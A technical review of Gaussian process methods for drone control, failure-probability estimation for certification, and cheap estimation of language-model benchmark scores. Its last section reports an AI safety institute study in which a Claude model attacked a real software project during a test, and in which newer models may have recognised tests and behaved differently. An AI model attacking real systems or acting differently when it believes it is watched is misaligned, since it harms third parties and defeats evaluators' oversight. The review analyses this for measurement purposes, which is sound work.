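A quadrotor in wind follows its path more closely if its controller reacts more strongly to errors, but strong reactions make the thrust and torque change abruptly. Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, predict the disturbing forces and torques and cancel them, so that weaker reactions are enough. They fit six Gaussian processes, one for each of three forces and three torques, to 1,162 simulated samples, using squared exponential kernels with a separate length scale for each of 20 inputs. The correction fades out as the posterior standard deviation rises.

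The table gives results for a strong simulated disturbance. The target was a position error of at most 0.1 metres at the end of a 20-second flight.

| Controller | Final position error (metres) | Typical rate of torque change, first 3 seconds (newton metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reactions | 0.351 | 5.7 |
| Strong reactions | 0.190 | 8.2 |
| Weak reactions with Gaussian processes | 0.028 | 6.1 |

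Without learning, even the strongest reactions the team tried left an error of 0.134 metres. With a learned model the error was 0.028 metres, and updating the model during the flight reduced it only slightly further, to 0.025 metres.

Under the theorem, if the model's error bound is small enough, the tracking error shrinks to within the target and stays there with a chosen probability. The simulations don't test this, because the team chose the strength of the reactions by trying several values instead of computing the bound. Prediction was also easy for the Gaussian processes, because the training data came from disturbances of the same strength, and the 20 inputs included this strength, which a real drone would have to estimate.

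### Hardware tests and prior knowledge

Of the three 2026 studies above, only the reinforcement learning study includes a hardware test, and that test didn't use a Gaussian process. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates its Gaussian process method on a physical robot arm that handles unfamiliar objects. The method is for robots whose movements have partly random outcomes, such as a rover that skids on sand. SafeOpt can jump from one setting to another, but a rover has to pass through the states in between. A state therefore counts as safe only if the rover can reach it and return from it without passing through unsafe states, whichever way it skids.

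The table lists the main things that each method's guarantee takes as known before the first test.

| Method | Tested on | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, as tested by Fiedler and colleagues | Artificial functions | A safe input, the kernel, and limits on the norm, slope and noise |
| LoSBO | Artificial functions | A safe input, and limits on the slope and noise |
| *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* | Simulated pendulum | A backup controller and its safe zone, the kernel, and limits on the norm and noise |
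| Vignola and colleagues | Simulated pendulum and cart, real car (with neural networks) | The kernel, a norm limit, the noise level, and a prior model accurate enough to guarantee one safe policy |
| Colombo and colleagues | Simulated quadrotor | A controller that is stable without disturbances, the kernel, a norm limit, and the region in which the drone will stay |
| Shinde and colleagues | Simulations, real robot arm | A safe starting region, the kernel, a norm limit, and the probabilities of each movement's outcomes |

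## Estimating how often a system fails in simulation

A crash in a simulator uses only computing time, so testers can look for failures instead of avoiding them. They usually want to know the probability P that the system fails in a situation drawn at random from its operating distribution.

The simplest way to estimate a system's failure probability P is to simulate n random situations and take the fraction that end in failure. The standard error of this estimate is √(P(1 − P)/n). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate how many tests are needed when P is 1 in 100,000. Reducing the standard error to 10% of P takes about ten million tests, or 116 days of computing at one second per test. Only about 100 of those tests would end in failure, and the estimate's relative precision depends almost entirely on that number.

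### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the operating distribution and the tester draws situations from another distribution q(x), the estimate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if test i fails and 0 if it passes. Suppose that one landing in 1,000 takes place in thick fog, and that a runway detector fails in 1% of those landings and never otherwise, so P is 1 in 100,000. If half of the simulated landings are foggy, each foggy failure gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 20,000 tests then give a standard error of 10%, which is 500 times fewer than random testing needs.

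The estimate is unbiased as long as q is positive wherever a failure can occur, but it can still be wrong nearly every time. Suppose the detector also fails in one clear-weather landing in a million. The 10,000 clear-weather tests have only a 1% chance of including such a failure. If one occurs, it has a weight of about 2 and adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, which is nine times the true total. So the estimate will usually be slightly too low and occasionally far too high.

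Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that with the best possible q, a single test gives P exactly. This q is the operating distribution restricted to failures, which makes every weight equal to P. Constructing it requires already knowing P, so practical methods approximate it. Kim and colleagues learned q from language models' failures on maths problems and needed up to 156 times fewer model calls than random testing.

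### Bayesian Safety Validation

Because a Gaussian process treats results under similar conditions as correlated, a surrogate fitted to a few hundred simulated landings can predict the results of hundreds of thousands more without running the simulator.

Moss and colleagues' version, Bayesian Safety Validation, models the log-odds of failure with a Matérn 1/2 kernel whose length scale and prior standard deviation are both fixed at about 0.90. The log-odds at two points one unit apart then have a prior correlation of 0.33. Both input variables share the length scale, so a change of one degree in glide slope lowers the correlation as much as a change of one nautical mile, unless the user rescales the inputs.

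They chose this rough kernel because it allows results at neighbouring conditions to differ a lot, which suits a deterministic system that switches abruptly from pass to fail. A smoother kernel may be better if the result at each condition depends on chance. In *Probabilistic Reachability for Uncertain Stochastic Hybrid Systems via Gaussian Processes*, Vasileva, Shmarov and Zuliani prove that for a broad class of such systems, the failure probability is an infinitely differentiable function of the conditions. The proof requires the distributions of the random quantities to vary smoothly with the conditions.

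Let F(x) be the predicted failure probability and σ(x) the posterior standard deviation. Each round chooses three tests:

1. The uncertainty rule picks the condition with the largest σ(x), with extra weight on likely conditions.
2. The boundary rule picks the condition with the largest F(x)(1 − F(x)) + 0.1σ(x), with the same extra weight. The first term peaks where F(x) is one half.
3. The failure rule draws at random from the operating distribution, restricted to conditions where F(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least one half.

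The extra weight fades from round to round, so the first two rules gradually turn to unlikely conditions as well.

For a deterministic system with two inputs, the final estimate uses a grid of 500 by 500 conditions. It counts a condition as a failure if F(x) is at least one half, and computes

P̂ = (sum of p(x) over predicted failures) / (sum of p(x) over the whole grid).

For a system with random results, the method instead applies importance weights to the actual test results.

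### Results on artificial problems

Moss and colleagues first tried Bayesian Safety Validation on three artificial problems with known failure probabilities. Random testing and an adaptive form of importance sampling each used 252,500 tests per run. Bayesian Safety Validation was more accurate with far fewer tests, converging within 1,000 on every problem and after roughly 100 on two. On one problem, random testing produced no usable estimate.

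This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the surrogate from that of the three rules, so a second experiment fits the same Gaussian process to 999 tests chosen in different ways. The table gives the error as a percentage of the true failure probability.

| Problem | Best of four simple designs | The three rules |
|---|---|---|
| One region, shaped like the runway detector's failures | 26% (uniform random) | 0.7% |
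| Two separate squares | 17% (uniform random) | 0.7% |
| Three smooth regions | 0.3% (regular grid) | 0.1% |

The rules made a large difference on the first two problems and little on the third.

The team also tested the rules separately on the two squares, with 90 tests per run and five runs. The boundary rule alone had an error of 94%, presumably because it kept refining the edge of one square and not the other. The uncertainty rule alone had an error of 4.4%, nearly as good as the 3.6% for all three rules together, and adding just one of the other rules to it made the estimate worse. With only five runs, the gap between 4.4% and 3.6% could easily be due to chance. The other two rules more clearly help engineers who want to fix the system, because the most likely failure found with all three rules was about eight times as likely in operation as the one found with the uncertainty rule alone.

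### The runway detector

For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed that the glide slope is normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. They assumed that distances follow the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, cut off at 4 nautical miles, so short distances are the most common.

The method ran 999 tests, 571 of which were failures. It estimated a failure probability of 0.58%, and the estimate had settled after just over 400 tests. With 999 random tests, the team would have expected only about six failures and a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points.

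The detector's true failure probability is unknown, so the study can't show how accurate the 0.58% estimate is. About 17,000 random tests would have given an independent estimate with a relative standard error of 10%. That is a lot of simulated images, but probably feasible for a detector meant for use in flight.

### Use in aircraft certification

Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, provided the detector and funded the study. Moss and colleagues say their work was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of such an aircraft.

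Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain how the estimate fits in. Engineers list the ways each function can fail and assign each a tolerable probability based on how serious it is. In the paper's illustrative analysis, the detector may miss the runway in at most one approach in 10,000. Other parts of the aircraft check the detector's output, so a miss would not normally cause a crash. An estimate of 0.58% is 58 times too high, and the paper suggests what a company could do about it:

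- It could use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where the paper says it would meet the requirement.
- It could improve the network. The certification team would describe the failures to the developers in general terms, so that they can't simply train on the test images.
- It could repeat some of the simulated tests in real flights to check the simulator and the surrogate.

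However, the requirement applies to a whole approach, while the estimate of 0.58% is for a single image at a random angle and distance. An approach passes through many distances, so the chance of missing the runway in at least one image is higher. But one miss may not matter, because tracking software follows the runway from image to image. A certification argument would therefore need a model of whole approaches.

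The 2023 paper also reports 0.58% after only 33 rounds with a different operating distribution, whose standard deviations are 0.3 degrees for the glide slope and 1.5 nautical miles for the distance. This change raises the share of cases beyond 2 nautical miles from 4.5% to 18%. The share with a glide slope more than 1 degree away from the usual 3 degrees falls from 4.6% to 0.09%. Depending on where the failures are, the estimate could rise about fourfold or fall by a factor of 50. An exact match would be quite a coincidence, so the second figure is best treated as an illustration.

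*Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (Joby Aviation, 2026) reports that a Cessna Caravan taxied, took off and landed by itself on a 3,199-mile journey, with a safety pilot aboard who never touched the controls. *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed* (Szondy, 2026) links Joby's system to Xwing. A handful of successful landings is too few to distinguish a failure probability of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

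Estimating such probabilities for certification is still an unsettled problem. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, wrote a report for the FAA on a network that helps to keep an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. Among the open questions, they list how to quantify the failure probabilities of machine learning models in the way engineers do for ordinary sensors. (The report is not FAA policy.)

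### Why the estimate isn't unbiased

Moss and colleagues describe their estimate as unbiased, which is true of importance sampling when the yᵢ are results from the system under test. For a deterministic system, though, their method uses the surrogate's thresholded predictions instead, so it computes the surrogate's failure probability, however fine the grid. If the surrogate wrongly predicts a pass in conditions that make up 0.3% of operation, and makes no other errors, the estimate is 0.3 percentage points too low.

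The version for random systems uses real results and, as the paper describes it, weights each test by the distribution of the rule that chose it. The failure rule never tests conditions where the surrogate confidently predicts a pass, so its tests can't represent the whole operating distribution. With equal numbers of tests from each rule and a surrogate that has located all the failures, these weights would overstate a small failure probability by about 50%. Weighting every test by the average of the three rules' distributions avoids this.

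Reliability engineers have long known that surrogates can be biased, and *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes combining them with sampling to correct very small failure probabilities. Renganathan and Booth give an exact formula for the correction, which in words is

P = (surrogate's failure probability) + (probability of a missed failure) − (probability of a false alarm).

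They estimate the last two terms from simulator runs and conclude that the total is unbiased, but these are the same runs that trained the surrogate. A Gaussian process without a noise term passes exactly through its training data, so its output matches the simulator's on every run, and the estimated correction is always zero (apart from rounding errors). In experiments, the method settled on an accurate estimate of a 1 in 11,000 failure probability after about 200 runs. The correction can't have contributed to this, so the result is evidence that the surrogate fitted a smooth test function well.

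*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to find a region where failures seem common, then estimates the failure rate from new, independent tests drawn from a mixture of that region and the operating distribution. In a simulated quadrotor example, 15% of the new tests came from the region and 85% from the operating distribution. This mixture caps every importance weight at 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18, so a failure outside the region can't distort the estimate much.

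The Gaussian process missed some of the quadrotor's failures, but the new tests could still find them. With a million tests and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the upper limit on the failure probability was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for a million plain random tests. The true value was about 1.37%.

### Failure regions between the tests

A surrogate can also miss an entire failure region that is narrower than the gaps between tests. Suppose the runway detector fails in a region 0.1 degrees wide and 0.1 nautical miles long, close to the runway and near a 3-degree glide slope. Under the study's operating distribution, this region would contain more than 0.6% of cases, and missing it would more than halve the estimate. Covering the range of angles and distances with tests 0.1 degrees and 0.1 nautical miles apart would take about 2,300 tests, and the study had 999. The study's tests were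 concentrated in likely conditions, which helps. But adding roll angle and time of day, with 40 values each, would raise the number of tests needed to cover the range to 3.7 million.

The kernel determines the probability the model assigns to such a region. In this example, f is positive for a failure and negative for a pass, and its prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two tests one length scale apart both pass, with f = −1. The table gives the posterior for the point halfway between them.

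| Kernel | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | −1.10 | 0.17 | 1 in 6.5 billion |
| Matérn 5/2 | −1.09 | 0.31 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Matérn 3/2 | −1.06 | 0.41 | 1 in 200 |
| Matérn 1/2 | −0.89 | 0.68 | 1 in 10 |

The two test results are the same in every row, yet the probability of a hidden failure ranges from negligible to 10%. Thresholding discards this information: the posterior mean is negative for all four kernels, so the final estimate always counts the midpoint as a certain pass. The Matérn 1/2 kernel that Moss and colleagues chose allows for narrow failure regions, but their final formula does not account for them.

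To include the surrogate's doubt, a tester can draw many complete functions from the posterior, threshold each one and compute its failure probability. The average of these probabilities is the model's best estimate, and their spread is its uncertainty. (Bayesian quadrature gives an exact formula for the average of f itself, but not for the average after thresholding.)

Even this spread depends on how the user chooses to turn passes into numbers, because pass/fail results give no measured value of f. Putting passes at −2 instead of −1 lowers the Matérn 1/2 probability in the table from 10% to 0.5%.

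### Reporting a failure probability

Readers of a safety report need to know what the estimate refers to, such as one image or one approach, and which simulator produced it. They also need the operating distribution and the evidence for it. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate depends heavily on this distribution and recommend learning it from flight records. Trying an alternative distribution takes little computation, because only the values of p(x) in the grid formula change. For example, a tester could report the estimate for glide slope standard deviations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 degrees. If an alternative gives much weight to conditions with few tests, it's worth running more tests there first.

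The tester should also report the kernel, its hyperparameters and whether these were fixed or fitted to the data. The tester can then repeat the calculation with a shorter length scale and with a rougher or smoother kernel, and give the spread across posterior draws for each. If halving the length scale raises the upper end of the spread from 0.7% to 3%, the tests haven't established how often the system fails.

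Finally, the tester should freeze the surrogate and run a batch of independent random tests from the operating distribution. Suppose the failure probability computed from the surrogate is 0.58%, and the surrogate predicts all of 1,000 new results correctly. With 95% confidence, missed failures then make up at most 0.3% of operation, so the true failure probability is at most 0.88%. Without the surrogate, six failures in 1,000 random tests would give an upper limit of about 1.2%. If the tester refits the surrogate to this batch, checking it again requires a new batch.

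The surrogate helps much less with very rare failures. Even if it predicts no failures, it takes about 30,000 random tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that missed failures occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. A claim of 1 in 10,000 based on 999 tests therefore relies on the kernel to rule out failures between the tests.

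## Estimating benchmark scores and finding failures of generative models

A test of a generative model is a question or request, and marking the answer may require a paid expert. Testers usually want to estimate the average score over a whole benchmark and find some examples of failures. A Gaussian process can help with both if results on some questions help predict results on others.

### The uncertainty of an average

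Let f(x) be the model's score on item x, and let S be its average score over the M items of a benchmark. An average of jointly normal variables is itself normal, so the posterior for f gives an exact posterior for S:

mean of S = (1/M) Σⱼ μₙ(xⱼ)

variance of S = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ kₙ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Statisticians call this Bayesian quadrature, after an old word for computing an integral. The double sum covers every pair of items, including each item paired with itself. For a benchmark of 100 items, it contains 100 variances and 9,900 covariances, so even small covariances soon dominate the total.

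Suppose each of the 100 predicted scores has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 0.2/√100 = 0.02. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.04 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3) = 0.0123 and its standard deviation is 0.11. Adding more items of the same kind would hardly reduce it. A tester who assumed independence would report ±0.04 as a 95% interval, but it would contain the true average only about 28% of the time.

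The same correlation makes the average quicker to learn. A test at x reduces the variance of S by

[(1/M) Σⱼ kₙ(x, xⱼ)]² / (kₙ(x, x) + σ²),

which is large if the score at x has a high covariance with many other scores. In the correlated example, one noiseless test lowers the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.09, and ten lower it to 0.05. In the independent example, ten tests lower it only from 0.020 to 0.019.

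### ProEval's two sources of covariance

ProEval, which Google DeepMind released in April 2026, applies Bayesian quadrature to benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and safety judgements. Huang and colleagues score each answer 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and use the variance formula above to choose the next question. They get the prior in two ways.

If other models have already answered the same questions, the prior mean for a question is those models' average score on it, and the prior covariance between two questions is the sample covariance of the models' scores on them. For example, if two of five earlier models failed both question A and question B, and the other three passed both, the two questions have a correlation of 1.

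For a new benchmark, ProEval instead applies a Matérn kernel to embeddings of the questions. It either uses the embeddings unchanged or adjusts them with a small network trained by maximising the likelihood of earlier models' scores on other benchmarks.

The sample covariance has two weaknesses. First, a question that every earlier model passed has a prior variance of zero, so under the prior the new model is certain to pass it too, which is a bad assumption for a safety test. Second, a covariance matrix estimated from N models has rank at most N − 1. The study used 16 models, which leaves at most 15 sources for any target and a rank of at most 14. Fourteen noiseless results on suitable questions would then determine the scores on all the others. ProEval's noise term keeps the variance above zero, but the prior still allows the new model to differ from the old ones in only 14 independent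 ways.

### Errors on a 1% budget

The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model since superseded by newer ones, on 1% of each benchmark, such as 15 of the 1,534 law questions from MMLU. The table gives the absolute error in the estimated failure rate for five of the nine benchmarks. StrategyQA has yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning, GSM8K has school maths problems, and ToxicChat and DICES compare a model's safety judgements with those of people. In the last two columns, ProEval had no results from any model on the benchmark.

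| Benchmark | Random sample | ProEval, other models' scores | ProEval, raw embeddings | ProEval, adjusted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU law | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
| GSM8K | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
| StrategyQA | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| ToxicChat | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.099 |
| DICES | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.260 | 0.252 |

When ProEval used other models' scores, it beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. It was much less reliable on new benchmarks, where it beat random sampling on six of the nine with raw embeddings and on only four with adjusted embeddings. On DICES, both versions had more than twice the error of a random sample.

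The errors for random sampling are averages over five runs, but ProEval always picks the same questions, so each of its errors comes from a single run and could be low by chance. The same prior with randomly chosen questions gave an average error of 0.048 on MMLU law, which suggests that the choice of questions helped there. The choice made no real difference on DICES, where random questions gave an error of 0.064.

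Huang and colleagues also report that ProEval often came within one percentage point of the true score after one or two questions. One or two pass/fail answers give very little information about a model, so most of that accuracy must come from the prior. In effect, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as the models chosen to predict its score. A tester can't tell when the error has dropped below one point without knowing the true score.

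The Gaussian process treats these 0-or-1 scores as normally distributed measurements. The team also tried a Gaussian process classifier with Laplace's method, which had errors of 0.165 on StrategyQA and 0.052 on SVAMP, another set of maths problems. The model that assumes normal measurements, with adjusted embeddings, had errors of 0.022 and 0.017. The team says it would need to study classifiers further to draw firm conclusions. The normal assumption fits individual answers poorly, but this probably matters less in an average than in a claim about one question. Rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 before averaging was risky, much like thresholding in Bayesian Safety Validation. It raised the error on MMLU law from 0.006 to 0.083, though it helped on some other benchmarks.

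### Source models that behave differently

The prior assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. For Gemma 3 12B, a small model that makes different errors from most of the others, ProEval's error on GSM8K was 0.298, compared with 0.063 for a random sample. The same problem occurred with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, on DICES, where the error was 0.184 for ProEval and 0.060 for a random sample.

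To avoid this, ProEval groups models by their answers on other benchmarks and uses only sources from the target's group. If the group has fewer than three models, it gives no estimate. In 78 trials with 20 questions each, grouping alone had a mean error of 0.039, worse than the 0.028 from using every other model. Withholding estimates in 17 of the trials lowered the mean error to 0.027, so most of the benefit came from withholding estimates rather than from grouping. Grouping also requires the target's results on other benchmarks, which a new model may not have.

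### What the guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased and that, with probability 1 − δ, it stays within a certain distance of the estimate they would get from the true prior. That distance is proportional to

√(M / (N − t − 2)),

where M is the number of items, N the number of source models and t the number of tests. With 15 source models and 15 tests, the denominator is −2, so the theorem gives no bound at all.

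According to the paper, the bound is informative only if the number of source models grows faster than the number of items, a condition that developers who test many versions of a model may meet. But with 1,534 items, 15 tests, 95% confidence, and signal and noise variances that add up to 0.25 (the largest variance a pass/fail score can have), the full formula gives a bound on the error below 1 only with about two million source models. An error of 1 is the difference between failing everything and failing nothing.

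The theorem also assumes that the target's scores come from the same prior as the source models' scores. Gemma 3 12B apparently violated this assumption, and adding more source models of the usual kind would not have helped. The evidence for ProEval therefore comes from its experiments.

### Searching for failures

To find failures, ProEval keeps the questions whose predicted failure score plus β posterior standard deviations exceeds a threshold, and tests the one with the largest variance. A second version generates new questions by giving a language model some of the questions that the target seems likely to fail and asking for a harder one with the same pattern of reasoning. A third version also specifies a topic, favouring topics that have produced failures or that it has seldom tried, so that the search doesn't keep producing variations on one problem.

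The table shows the share of questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in searches of 100 questions. The searches that involved a Gaussian process used raw embeddings.

| Source of the questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions, chosen at random | 17% | 7% |
| Existing questions, chosen by ProEval | 48% | 30% |
| New questions, written without examples | 30% | 7% |
| New questions, from random examples | 22% | 6% |
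| New questions, from ProEval's examples | 40% | 28% |
| New questions, from ProEval's examples and topics | 26% | 31% |

Choosing the examples with the Gaussian process clearly helped, since the same method with random examples found far fewer failures. Prescribing topics had mixed results. On StrategyQA it found fewer failures than writing questions without examples, although the paper states that its methods beat that baseline for every target. These percentages don't estimate how often the model fails in use, because the search selects for hard questions.

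A more serious problem is that some of the failures aren't real. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions and also supplied the correct answers. The team checked 80 of them by hand and found that 8 had wrong answers. On 5 of the 8, the target had given the same wrong answer and so counted as passing, from which the team concludes that the true failure rate is higher than reported. Eight questions are thin evidence for that, and the paper's own examples point the other way. It prints five new maths problems that the target failed, and at least three of them are faulty:

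- One has two clues about a boy's age, which imply that he is 25.5 and 13.3 years old.
- One requires a quiz contestant to have given 3.75 wrong answers.
- One asks how much of a rug four squares leave uncovered, without giving the size of the squares.

A search for failures tends to collect questions like these, because a faulty question makes the target's answer differ from the answer key just as a real error does. Evaluators should therefore check each failure by hand before adding it to a safety report.

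### BayesAME and when to stop

ProEval leaves the number of tests to the user. Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, present a method, also from Google DeepMind, that decides for itself when it has tested enough. It uses only earlier models' scores. The covariance between items x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−b d(x, x′)),

where d is the average squared difference between the earlier models' scores on the two items. For pass/fail scores, d is simply the share of earlier models that passed one item and failed the other. With b = 1, two items that a fifth of the models scored differently have a correlation of 0.82. The method fits s² and b to the target's results by marginal likelihood.

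This squared exponential kernel on score vectors avoids both weaknesses of the sample covariance. Every item has the same prior variance, even if all earlier models passed it, and the rank can reach the number of distinct score patterns. Items with identical patterns share one underlying ability, plus a noise term that is larger for bigger groups.

BayesAME averages the measured scores of tested items with predictions for the rest, so its error disappears once every item has been tested. ProEval instead averages smoothed predictions for all items, including tested ones, so its estimate can still be wrong after the whole benchmark has been tested.

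Testing stops once the estimate has moved by no more than 0.005 over the last 30 tests and the 95% interval for the average is narrower than a limit set by the user (between 0.005 and 0.03 in the experiments). With few source models, many items have identical score patterns. BayesAME then picks items at random, because its usual rule can bias the estimate when one group is much larger than the others.

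A version for several new models links their scores by coregionalization. It needed fewer tests when the models behaved alike, but was slightly worse than separate estimates when they didn't. Neither adding embeddings of the questions nor using likelihoods designed for pass/fail or bounded scores improved on the simple normal model.

### New models that outperform the old ones

Using earlier models' results to predict a new model's score seems least safe when the new model is better than all of them, which is also when developers most need a quick estimate. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample of test items and fitting a regression to predict the remaining results beat most of the more elaborate methods. When the new models were stronger than the ones used for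 fitting, few methods beat the plain average of a random sample, and they concluded that prediction fails "just when it is most needed".

Their own method was an exception, though its gains were modest. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe it as a regression on earlier models' scores, fitted to a random sample of questions and then corrected for bias. Suppose the regression predicts an average of 80% over the whole benchmark. On the sampled questions it predicts 82%, but the model scores 90%. Adding the difference of 8 points gives an estimate of 88%. If the regression is poor, the correction removes most of the damage, because the sample is random. (The correction is a little too small if the same questions served to fit the regression, which is a milder form of the problem with Renganathan and Booth's correction.)

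Cordero Encinar and colleagues say their results overturn these doubts. For each benchmark, they took the ten best models as targets, discarded the next 20%, and predicted from a random half of the rest. They also ran an easier comparison with randomly chosen targets. The table gives the error averaged over all sample sizes, with more weight on large samples, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and IFEval tests whether models follow instructions. Graded scores are the probabilities a model assigned to the correct answer.

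| Benchmark and scores | Targets | BayesAME | Corrected regression | Average of random sample | ProEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, pass/fail | Random | 62 | 67 | 76 | 96 |
| GPQA, pass/fail | Stronger | 69 | 73 | 82 | 418 |
| IFEval, pass/fail | Random | 50 | 57 | 72 | 79 |
| IFEval, pass/fail | Stronger | 58 | 61 | 65 | 1,017 |
| MMLU-Pro, graded | Random | 13 | 17 | 28 | 83 |
| MMLU-Pro, graded | Stronger | 27 | 31 | 41 | 571 |

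BayesAME had a lower error than the random average in every comparison. For stronger targets, its error was 10% to 31% lower with pass/fail scores and 29% to 50% lower with graded scores. Since the error of a random sample falls roughly with the square root of its size, a 10% reduction is equivalent to running about a quarter more tests, and a 31% reduction to running about twice as many. These savings are useful but much smaller than the 8-to-65-fold savings in the ProEval paper.

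The two groups disagree less than they seem to. The corrected regression, a Bayesian version of the method from Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, trailed BayesAME by only 1% to 7% for stronger targets with pass/fail scores. BayesAME picked its questions at random in four of those six comparisons, so most of the gain with pass/fail scores came from better use of a random sample. Choosing questions carefully helped mainly with graded scores, and most of these benchmarks used a kind that a tester can compute only with access to the model's probabilities. A real advance could also open a wider gap between old and new models than the 20% that the experiment left out.

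ProEval did worse than the average of a random sample in 23 of the 24 comparisons in BayesAME. The difference from ProEval's own results may be due to how the two papers tested the method. BayesAME ran it without its rule for declining to answer and used a measure that gives most weight to large samples, where a random average becomes nearly exact and ProEval's errors persist. The ProEval paper tested it on 1% of the items. Both sets of results are consistent with a strong prior that helps when there are very few tests and the new model resembles the old ones, and does harm otherwise.

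### Simpler surrogates

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, predicts scores without a Gaussian process. It gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and predicts success from the difference. A single ability number can't represent a model that is good at law and bad at arithmetic. According to Cordero Encinar and colleagues, reliable estimates also require hundreds or thousands of earlier models. In their comparison, item response theory was worse than the random average for stronger targets on every benchmark.

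A random sample is hard to beat on average, but it occasionally gives a badly wrong estimate. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the tendency of models to fail on the same questions. If a sample happens to be easy, every model's score comes out too high, and adding more models doesn't average the error away. The formula for this shared error has the same form as the correlated average above, with the correlation between models in place of the correlation between questions. Comparing two models on the same sample cancels much of the error, but comparing one model with a fixed safety limit does not.

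Their remedy, BestRand, is very simple:

1. Run a few inexpensive models on a large pool of questions.
2. Draw many random subsets from the pool.
3. Keep the subset on which those models' average scores are closest to their averages over the whole pool.
4. Test the new model on that subset.

On 44 text benchmarks, with samples of 2% to 50% of the questions, BestRand's mean error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for random samples. Random samples beat four of the five published methods the study tried. BestRand seems a sensible choice for someone who only needs a score. But it doesn't produce a posterior, so it can't identify individual questions that the model is likely to fail.

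### Whether the intervals can be trusted

Both Gaussian process methods compute an uncertainty for the average score, but neither paper reports how often the resulting intervals contain the true score (their coverage). ProEval's evaluation covers only the size of the errors. The omission is more serious for BayesAME, which uses the interval's width to determine when to stop testing. Cordero Encinar and colleagues write that a stopping rule needs intervals that reflect the real uncertainty, and that existing methods often lack them, but their experiments measure the error at the stopping point instead of coverage.

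One concern is that the width of BayesAME's interval depends on a noise variance that the team set by hand, to either 0.0001 or 0.1 depending on how many score patterns repeat. The prior also does not account for new models generally doing better than old ones. If the target is stronger on nearly all questions, the prediction errors for untested items will mostly have the same sign, and the double sum will be too small unless the kernel gives distant items enough correlation.

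The data for a coverage test already exist, because the BayesAME study used between 44 and 448 fully scored models per benchmark. A tester can treat each model in turn as new, run the method until it stops, and count how often its 95% interval contains the known score. Using only weaker models as sources would make the test relevant to new systems. If only 70% of the intervals contained the true score, the tester could widen the intervals or lower the stopping limit before relying on them.

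### From questions to capabilities

*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) applies a similar approach to whole skills. A language model divides a field such as mathematics into narrow capabilities and writes questions for each. A statistical model over embeddings of the capabilities then predicts the target model's score on untested capabilities and helps choose which to test next.

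Similar embeddings probably predict similar scores more reliably for capabilities than for single questions, because a capability's score is an average over several questions, which cancels out much of the variation specific to each one. The predictions still cover only the capabilities that the language model listed. A dangerous skill missing from the list has no embedding and no predicted score, so the posterior standard deviation can't reveal it.

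### Models that recognise tests

All of these methods assume that the same function f describes the model in testing and in use, which may be false if the model can tell that it is in a test. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The paper describes replays of a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less and stated more often that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate could reflect safer behaviour in general or only in tests. However, not all the evidence points towards test recognition, since telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate.

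One way to represent the problem is to give f a second input, which is 1 in tests and 0 in use. Every benchmark result then has a 1 for this input, but the tester needs to predict the failure rate when it is 0. Suppose the average failure rate has a prior standard deviation of 0.1 in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Even if the tester learns the failure rate in tests exactly, the standard deviation of the rate in use is still 0.1 × √(1 − 0.81) = 0.044. BayesAME might stop with an interval 0.01 wide for the benchmark, while the corresponding interval for use would be 0.17 wide.

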